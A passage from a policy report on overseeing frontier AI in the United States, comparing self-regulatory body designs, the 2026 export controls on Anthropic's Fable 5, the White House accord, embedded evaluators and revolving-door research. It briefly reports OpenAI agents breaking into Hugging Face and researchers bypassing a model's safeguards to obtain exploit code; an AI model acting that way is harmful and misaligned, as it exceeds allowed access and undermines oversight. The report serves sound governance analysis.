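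The threat works only if the supervisor could write a tolerable rule itself. If it lacked the necessary engineers, companies would have little reason to fear it, or they might fear a clumsy rule so much that they offered a weak one just good enough to prevent it. Giving the supervisor final approval also has a drawback, because in Dessein's model of delegation, an expert who expects to be overruled hides information. Thomas would limit that risk by restricting the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules and requiring it to give reasons that a court could review.

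Thomas would keep the examiners who enforce the standards separate from the people who design the tests. The examiners would audit how companies choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Even models that a company used only internally would have to pass safety evaluations, so the plan covers the kind of activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Most disputes would end in an agreement to fix the problem. A company could appeal a formal ruling to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

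The SRO would need highly paid staff. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. The money would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If the SRO employed 200 engineers at that cost, their pay would be $200 million, or 0.2% of $100 billion in spending on computing. The law would set upper and lower limits on the levy's rate, and the supervisor would approve the budget.

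Thomas also wants to strengthen safety staff inside the companies. Each company would appoint safety officers, who would sit on a joint committee with direct access to the SRO's board. They might need a licence from the SRO to approve evaluations. An officer who refused to approve a dangerous model would then have a professional body to turn to and a qualification that other employers recognised, though the company would still pay their salary.

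Under this design, developers would take part in all four roles, from giving evidence to staffing the new body, but would not control the final decisions. The companies' September plan does not guarantee public officials a part in any of the four roles.

### Leading scientists or experienced overseers

Hassabis and Thomas want different kinds of people on the board. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls for "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". Thomas thinks board members need to understand AI but do not have to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They would approve rules and settle disputes, not write the rules or run the tests, so Thomas looks for judgement, political skill and experience of confronting managers. He compares the ideal member to an activist investor.

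Leading scientists would more easily tell when a company was exaggerating a technical difficulty, but many have worked for the companies they would oversee. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and Yann LeCun at Meta until 2025. Requiring strict independence would considerably shrink the pool of candidates, but relaxing the requirement would weaken the board's claim to be impartial.

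Thomas has the better argument for most of the seats. Examiners at Washington Mutual found the problems, but their superiors did not make the bank fix them, so a more distinguished scientist would not have helped. The board should still have a few members who can question technical evidence without relying on the staff, because some staff will be on loan from the companies.

The two designs would also treat companies differently at the start. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would voluntarily share models with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before companies could offer it in the United States. The body would first consult developers on its tests, then build its own secret tests so that companies could not train models to pass them. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development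 if the danger became serious enough.

| Feature | FINRA | Thomas | Hassabis | Companies' September plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | SEC | A supervisor built around CAISI | Federal oversight | None at the start |
| Participation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Voluntary at first | Undecided |
| Board | 12 independent and 10 industry governors | Independent majority of two or three | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
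| Funding | Members' fees | Levy on computing power | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Who decides which developers are covered | Congress and the SEC | The supervisor | The standards body | The standards body |

A review that starts 30 days before release would probably have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Hassabis does encourage developers to maintain strong internal security and vet important staff, but these measures would be voluntary at first.

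### Industry money and the credit-rating agencies

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before 2008. A bank that issued mortgage securities paid an agency such as Moody's to rate them, and could switch to another agency if it expected a better rating there. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

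The comparison with rating agencies is less damaging to Thomas's plan than it first appears. The agencies depended on customers who could leave, and so did the Office of Thrift Supervision, because the banks that paid its fees could change regulators. A broker can't switch to a more lenient FINRA, and under a compulsory levy, no developer could punish a strict examiner by withholding money. Companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, but those auditors are closer to the rating agencies because each company picks its own.

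The levy would not remove the industry's influence completely. Google, for example, both supplies computing power and develops models, so it would be a major payer as well as a member. Companies could also lobby Congress to lower the rate.

Nguyen and colleagues want a sharper separation, in which neutral funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards and AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Organisations with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing the security expertise of the research institute RAND with the Center for Democracy and Technology's knowledge of civil rights. They would also tie each company's financial contribution to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either.

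This arrangement would better protect the standards from commercial pressure, but it needs reliable, neutral funding. Congress can cut an annual appropriation, as Thomas points out, and charities can change their priorities. A compulsory levy is more dependable. Congress could direct a fixed share of the levy to an independent standards group, though that would still be industry money under the authors' strict test.

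Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that a majority of independent governors is enough. They worry about "composition drift", in which the conflicts of interest of the public's representatives change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. On a board like FINRA's, a united industry would win if just two independent governors sided with it. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments. Under Thomas's system, the industry must approve each independent governor, which would probably keep its harshest critics off the board.

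### Self-regulation and weak enforcement

In a September piece for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele bases the case against self-regulation on its record before financial crises. A relevant case is the voluntary programme that the SEC started in 2004 to supervise the largest investment banks. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both belonged to it when they collapsed in 2008. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme that September and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". Because a government agency ran the programme, its failure is stronger evidence against voluntary membership than against industry seats on a board.

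Supporters of an AI SRO can reply that they propose compulsory membership and a supervisor with the power to intervene. This reply works well for Thomas's plan, only partly for Hassabis's, which begins with voluntary reviews, and not at all for the September plan, which has no supervisor. 李 cites someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public worry without solving the problem.

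Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has objected that enforcement would be weak. Thomas concedes that enforcement is the least developed part of the existing proposals, but gives several reasons why an SRO might still act. Each developer wants examiners to scrutinise its rivals. The law would require the SRO to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it if it did not. The supervisor could also act directly against a company, so an SRO that did nothing would lose control of the case.

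Rivalry is the least reliable of these. It gives a company reason to support strict enforcement of rules that burden its competitors more, but no reason to support rules that would delay every company equally. In a body with only a few members, each may also go easy on the others and expect the same in return. FINRA's thousands of members would find this understanding much harder to maintain.

The supervisor's powers are a stronger safeguard, as long as the supervisor is willing to use them. Thomas would leave lighter penalties, such as extra tests, to the SRO and reserve large fines and the suspension of released models for the supervisor. The Commerce Department's action over Fable 5 shows that government can stop a company quickly without an SRO. An SRO would add regular inspections and predictable rules, but a procedure designed to end in settlements could be too slow for an emergency.

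Stan reports that nobody has specified what enforcement powers the companies' own body would have. It could presumably expel a member or publish that member's failures, but neither would have much effect if the company could keep selling its models.

### Testing AI compared with inspecting brokers

AI evaluators have less to go on than financial examiners, who can check a broker's accounts against written rules that have changed slowly. Nguyen and colleagues note that models quickly reach the top scores on standard tests, that test results contain unreported errors, and that a certificate can be out of date as soon as a developer changes the model. They recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and saying openly that early findings are provisional. Hassabis would revise the tests about every three months at first.

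The results may also be secret. An evaluation of an AI model might reveal how to carry out a cyberattack, whereas FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. Foreign spies would have strong reasons to target a body with early access to every leading model. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure, with ratings for the public, detailed findings for the developer and classified reports for people with security clearance. A small group in the intelligence services could advise on threats without writing the tests.

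This would make the body harder for outsiders to trust. If the most important findings are classified, the public can't check whether it has been too lenient. Nguyen and colleagues also expect allied governments to hesitate before accepting standards from an industry-funded American body. They think the public would distrust a body that tested only for the dangers companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs and privacy. Testing that prediction would require opinion research.

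### Smaller companies and open-weight models

Established companies could also use safety rules to keep out competitors. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have particular reason to worry because they can't control every copy. According to 李, the companies expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, but the new standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Competitors might therefore write the rules before Meta and these developers had a say.

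Hassabis answers part of this objection by exempting models below the frontier and reserving board seats for open-source representatives. But the body itself would choose the benchmarks that define the frontier. Thomas leaves that decision to the supervisor, which is safer. Thomas also argues that taking part costs little compared with training a frontier model. This is convincing for a direct competitor of OpenAI, but less so for a company that adapts someone else's open-weight model.

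Under Thomas's plan, companies that deploy open-weight models would follow the supervisor's rules instead of taking part in the SRO. The supervisor could test these models at public expense and list the ones that passed, so that each company did not have to repeat the tests. Companies could deploy only listed models and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. This could keep costs low for a small business that uses a listed model unchanged. Businesses and researchers who often modify models would find the rules harder to follow, because they would need to know which changes counted as weakening a safeguard.

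Foreign developers would also have to follow the rules without a vote. Thomas argues that they could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would not let a Chinese company help write American rules. Over time, countries could test their own companies' models and recognise each other's approvals, as Google proposed in June. Allies would probably find that easier to accept than an American body whose decisions they could not influence.

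### Constitutional limits

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes on AI policy, has pointed out constitutional limits on a body of this kind. American courts do not let Congress give a private organisation the final power to make binding rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the law that empowered horse racing's SRO because the supervising agency could not properly change the SRO's rules. Congress then gave the agency that power. In November 2024 another appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a member, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

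Thomas's design takes account of these limits. The supervisor would approve every rule, could edit some, and would hear appeals against punishments. But these powers could also let a partisan administration take over the SRO's work, so Thomas wants courts to review the supervisor's decisions.

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas sees an SRO as a way to recover some independence, because only the board could remove its members. But in 2010 the Court struck down part of the protection from dismissal for members of the board that oversees company auditors. The SEC appoints those members, whereas Thomas's board would mostly choose its own. A court might accept that distinction, but it would be harder to defend if Congress had named the board's first members.

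Thomas also says that Congress has never given an ordinary regulator the combination of high pay, industry funding and fast procedures that it has given SROs. But it has provided some of these separately. Bank supervisors, for example, collect fees from banks and can pay more than most of the civil service. A well-funded government agency is therefore a realistic alternative, although it would be very hard to get Congress to approve $1 million salaries.

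The companies' own body would avoid many of these constitutional problems because its standards would not be law. But without an exemption, competitors that agreed to delay releases or slow development could face antitrust claims. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that protects companies from such claims. CAISI would approve the standards, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed them. The companies would then have antitrust protection and a reason to comply, but they would have to accept the government oversight that their September plan leaves out.

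## Which agencies and auditors should oversee frontier AI in the United States

An industry-funded standards body would still need a capable government agency to oversee it and outsiders able to test models. The United States already has agencies and outside evaluators, but critics doubt both. Government agencies improvised in the summer of 2026 when two companies had powerful new models to release, and outside evaluators can see only what developers allow.

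### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, quotes a clause under which the order did not authorise compulsory licensing. A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

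On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both versions, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both versions off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on the Anthropic models through a letter requiring a licence before any export, including access for foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls extending export controls to AI models unprecedented. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government did not publish the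 letter, but Reuters obtained a copy, which warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

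The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

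### How thin the case was

If weaker models could do the same work, switching off Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own tests. Officials may also have feared that a better version of the technique would expose the hacking ability of Mythos 5, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. That fear could justify a short pause while engineers checked whether this was possible.

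The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government and others, so officials could have objected before the release. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department restricted a model whose protections its own specialists later rated highly. It may not have asked them in time, which would be a failure to use expertise it already had.

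Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

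Later in June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's. CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general release on 9 July.

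Officials publicly disagreed about whether Anthropic and OpenAI had needed permission to release their models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A White House official then said of GPT-5.6, "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A developer could not tell from these statements whether it needed permission to release its next model.

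Critics on the left and right objected. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) wanted published reasons and congressional oversight. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that restricting access would undercut the president's own strategy. Five Democratic senators questioned the government's "unpredictable approach" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a failure to hire experts and described the result to Politico as "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticised a separate White House request about Mythos for having no legal basis, but agreed that private companies should not decide alone how to release such capabilities.

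The executive order had called for a framework that would define which models the government reviews, for up to 30 days before release. The administration decided to show the framework only to companies that might take part, as Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. Outsiders could not read the rules, whereas in Europe everyone could read the drafts of the code of practice, although campaigners complained that developers had private workshops on it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers were unhappy too, and that critics warned the government might be deciding who got a head start.

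Some secrecy is reasonable for the tests and their results, but not for the criteria for choosing models or the steps in a review. The government could also have published the companies' edits with its replies. Peru's energy and communications regulators do something similar for proposed rules, listing the comments they receive and explaining why they accepted or rejected each one (von Knebel, *Bridging the Expertise Gap*).

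### Choosing a supervisor

Thomas compares the agencies that could supervise an industry body. Most of the comparison also applies if Congress instead lets an agency regulate developers directly.

| Candidate | Expertise | Security clearance | Culture | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Supervises self-regulatory bodies, but cannot test models | Lacks the necessary staff and facilities | Investor protection | President can remove commissioners |
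| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Already tests frontier models | Already works on national-security testing | The department tends to favour industry | Commerce secretary and White House |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumer protection and competition | Would need to build capacity for classified tests | Entrenched, with political baggage | President can remove commissioners |
| New agency | Would have to recruit, perhaps from CAISI | Would have to build or inherit it | None at first | President could remove its leaders |

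The SEC's experience of supervising FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, would help it judge whether a board was independent or a punishment fair, but not whether a model could design a pathogen. The SEC may not want the job either. Intelligize's *SEC Committee Push for AI Disclosures Sparks Regulatory Deja Vu* describes SEC Chair Paul Atkins and Commissioner Hester Peirce as wary of a larger role in AI. When news of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan for a FINRA-style regulator came out in July, the SEC's part in it was still unclear, according to Claims Journal (2026).

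The FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers, possibly including those that make false promises about safety. It is therefore useful for punishing broken commitments, but it has little experience judging whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

Thomas prefers to build on CAISI. He would split it by moving the testing of unreleased models and coordination with other agencies to a new supervisor within the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the non-regulatory body that now houses CAISI, would keep the work on standards, relations with other countries and assessments of foreign rivals' models. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026). A company's support for a regulator does not prove that the regulator will be weak, just as Olney's 1892 letter did not prove that railroads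 had captured their regulator.

### What has happened to CAISI

CAISI is the best qualified existing agency, but it is fragile. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The administration later renamed the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October it was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier, Lutnick had asked two White House officials to help manage the center.

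By November, officials at the center were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called the center "tiny" and said it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Closer ties to the White House may improve coordination, which failed badly in June, but outsiders can no longer check the center's findings against the government's decisions.

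A small testing agency also has to borrow staff and computing power from the companies it tests. Anthropic has promised to provide both, with its technical staff working beside government evaluators. Von Knebel warns that understaffed regulators come to depend on the industry for information and people, and that temporary help can deepen the dependence if the agency doesn't learn from it. Japan's nuclear regulator, which borrows engineers from power companies, has rules to keep them away from their own employers' applications. Similar American rules could let company staff explain a model but not design the test or write up the result.

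Keeping the supervisor in the Commerce Department also creates a conflict of mission. The department exists partly to promote American business, and Japan's METI likewise promoted Japanese industry while it housed the country's nuclear regulator. Thomas would separate the supervisor from the standards institute but keep it in the department, and he argues that the party in power will shape any agency's attitude wherever it sits. That is true of major decisions, but a commerce secretary whose job includes promoting industry could still influence hundreds of smaller ones that no president would notice.

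A new agency would avoid this problem, and Lawfare has published a proposal for one that would draw on CAISI's expertise. But Congress might take years to create it. In June a House committee advanced a more modest bill, which would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress could combine the two approaches by giving CAISI powers now and setting a date for its testers to move from the department to a new agency. The British government kept most of the FSA's staff when it split the agency, and supervision continued throughout.

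### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

The United States once routinely used independent commissions to protect regulation from political interference. In *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, the Supreme Court let Congress stop the president from dismissing FTC commissioners without a good reason, and lower courts applied the ruling to other multi-member boards. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The case concerned the FTC, but the reasoning undermines similar protection for most agencies that regulate companies.

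A president can now remove a commissioner who refuses to approve a favoured company's model, or who approves a disfavoured company's. Fear of such political bias already exists in AI. Some observers suspected that the government singled out Anthropic in June because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security reports the suspicion without endorsing it and notes that the Commerce Department could end it by publishing its reasons.

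The ruling removes one reason for preferring the SEC or the FTC to the Commerce Department, but Congress can still protect an agency in other ways. It can require the agency to publish its reasons, let companies and perhaps the public challenge them in court, and fund the agency from a levy. Protections like these did not prevent the 2025 cuts to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had independent funding and still ended up in court. But they did slow the process and make the administration defend itself in public, which no one could require over Fable 5.

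Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. The administration instead gave the leading role to its intelligence chief.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). At the event, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord contained four commitments but no dates.

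The companies agreed dates with the administration on 3 December, as Stan reports:

- They will form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026.
- They will hire external auditors by the same date.
- They will announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for them in place by 31 January 2027.
- They will aim for an independent committee of each company's board to review compliance by 31 January.

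The White House said the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents gained this kind of unexpected access to Hugging Face. But the standards are internal, so a company could meet the deadline with undemanding ones. The commitment on board reviews is weaker still, because the companies promised only to aim for a meeting.

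The accord is not legally binding, so a company that hires no auditor breaks only a promise to the president. The prospect of breaking that promise may strongly deter companies that need export licences or government contracts but only weakly deter others. The effect also depends on who is president and what that president wants from the company.

A task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force is implementing the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. None of the candidate agencies has both that experience and his access to the most secret information on threats. Two of the vice chairs came to government from the technology industry. Emil Michael was an executive at Uber, and Scott Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

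The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how government should handle AI. It asked the president's council of science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The companies' own standards are due before the task force's deadline, so officials may end up judging a system that is already running instead of designing one.

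The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly to set standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) expects Clayton to treat this as permission for an industry body, and warns that nobody will trust the six companies if they define safety for themselves. It recommends a second class of members, including hospitals and banks that use frontier models, government laboratories and public-interest groups. These members would have no vote, but they would advise on standards and could complain publicly, or to a government overseer, if the companies ignored them.

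### Who chooses the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Companies that sell shares to the American public also choose their financial auditors, but the law requires independent directors to make the choice, and a public board inspects the auditing firms. No such board inspects AI auditors, and they have no settled standards to audit against.

Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are appointed matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a system in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and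 pollution is easier to measure than an AI model's tendency to escape its controls. It still suggests that the accord could be cheaply improved by having the task force assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a common fund financed by the companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators already work much more closely with developers than an annual auditor would. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

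OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Access to AI companies has not so far stopped METR from publishing findings that the companies would not have chosen to publish about themselves. In November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Three months earlier, METR had reported how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

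The November report also shows the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic may also have wanted to keep its research secret, and readers cannot tell which motive mattered more. A law could require evaluators to send the full version to a government supervisor with security clearance. The supervisor could then decide whether each redaction was necessary, if it employed people who understood the evidence.

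METR depends less on developers' money than a commercial auditor does. Its policy has been to refuse payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Goodfire, by contrast, is a company whose investors have included Anthropic since 2025. An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer, which can refuse to renew its access. Nguyen and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

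Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to bank examiners is therefore too generous. A bank cannot remove its examiners or edit their findings, and the agency behind them can order changes. The examiners at Washington Mutual had that backing, but their superiors failed to act. METR's staff have no legal powers, and their influence comes mainly from publishing.

### A shortage of people

Excluding anyone who depends on a developer's goodwill would be the simplest way to avoid conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude most of the people who have tested a frontier model. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its founder was among the scientific advisers under discussion for the companies' standards body. An organisation that knows two rivals well can compare them, but if it misses a danger at one, it may miss the same danger at the other. OpenAI's use of four groups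 reduces this risk, especially if the groups use different methods and can criticise each other's work.

Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is easier to fix than the shortage of qualified people. Congress could give qualified evaluators a legal right to examine models, including those a company uses only internally, and forbid developers to withdraw access because of a critical report. Evaluators would still need a developer's cooperation, but they would no longer need its approval. These rules would protect evaluators' independence more than a ban on hiring former company employees, who may be the only people able to tell when a developer has hidden a problem.

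Training more evaluators will take years. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships in return for public service, which American intelligence agencies already use to compete with private employers. They also propose careers stable enough that evaluators do not treat the work as a step towards a job at a developer, and rules on conflicts of interest. If those rules are too strict at the start, the six companies will have very few auditors to choose from.

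## Studies of insiders in regulation and of public acceptance

Every redesign described so far changed the staff, the rules and the political pressure at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the insiders mattered. Researchers have made cleaner comparisons using large numbers of routine decisions, such as patent grants and bank ratings. Most of these studies examine the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

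### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence that regulators are lenient toward firms they might work for comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for better-paid work at law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

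The office assigns applications within each narrow technical field roughly at random, so examiners cannot choose a favoured firm's easiest cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann also adjusted for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's usual success rate. Examiners' approval rates were still 8.5 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, compared with an average approval rate of 63%. With fewer adjustments, the gap was as large as 11.9 points.

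An innocent explanation is that examiners come to admire a firm because it files good applications, and later join it for the same reason. Several other findings count against this:

- Examiners were also about 5 points more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their later employer, as if they were keeping their options open.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
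- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Those who stayed at the office were not.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anyone struck a deal, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern. They also do not conclude that the government should stop examiners from joining law firms. A ban could discourage able people from becoming examiners, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

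Favouritism is unusually easy at the patent office because supervisors approve most junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny, and each decision benefits one identifiable firm. An official would find it harder to trade a general rule on testing AI models for a job. The total damage to the patent system was probably small, because examiners who later became patent practitioners handled only 7% of applications, and only some of those came from the firms that hired them. Still, the finding strengthens the objection to company secondees at Japan's nuclear regulator.

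### Two examiners for the same bank

The evidence from bank supervision is different. Many American banks hold a state charter, and state and federal examiners take turns inspecting them every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two sets of examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rotation followed a fixed timetable, so a bank in trouble could not choose the easier examiner.

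Federal examiners were much tougher. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for the rating of a bank's managers, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. Banks with a gap one standard deviation larger (a measure of how widely figures typically spread) were about 40% more likely to become severely distressed later.

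Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at local banks. States whose examiners moved into finance more often were stricter. The local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap in strictness between its examiners and the federal ones was about 50% wider, presumably because state officials wanted to protect local jobs and lending. States that spent less of their budget on training, or had fewer experienced examiners, were also more lenient. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

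The training result makes it harder to tell bias from ignorance. In the theory of biased advice, an expert who knows too little errs in both directions. But a bank examiner who misses a problem gives too good a rating, so ignorance looks like leniency. Better training could therefore make regulators tougher without changing their loyalties.

Agarwal and colleagues compared two kinds of agency rather than people with and without ties to industry, which is the main weakness of their study for this report. The rotation makes the gap in ratings convincing, but the explanations for the gap rest on correlations between states. The test of the revolving door is especially uncertain because they used the share of examiners who later found jobs in finance to measure both the examiners' quality and their temptation to please banks. If good examiners are both tougher and easier to employ, their toughness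 could hide some favouritism.

The rotation also covered only fairly small banks that had done well at their last examination, so supervisors of a bank like Washington Mutual may behave differently. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in their 2013 manuscript that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but in the version published the next year they wrote only that it "may" do so.

### Where bank regulators go

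In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), three of the same economists, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators and tracked their job moves from 1988 to 2013. If regulators get private-sector jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave for private firms when their agency is strict, but if banks hire them for their knowledge of the rules, more should leave at those times.

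Departures to the private sector rose slightly in states and years with more severe enforcement orders, and arrivals from the private sector rose much more. This supports the view that banks want regulators for their skill, although Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve". State-level totals cannot show whether an examiner was lenient toward a particular bank. The sample also includes many people who never supervised a bank, because more than half of the CVs came from the Federal Reserve, where many jobs don't involve supervision.

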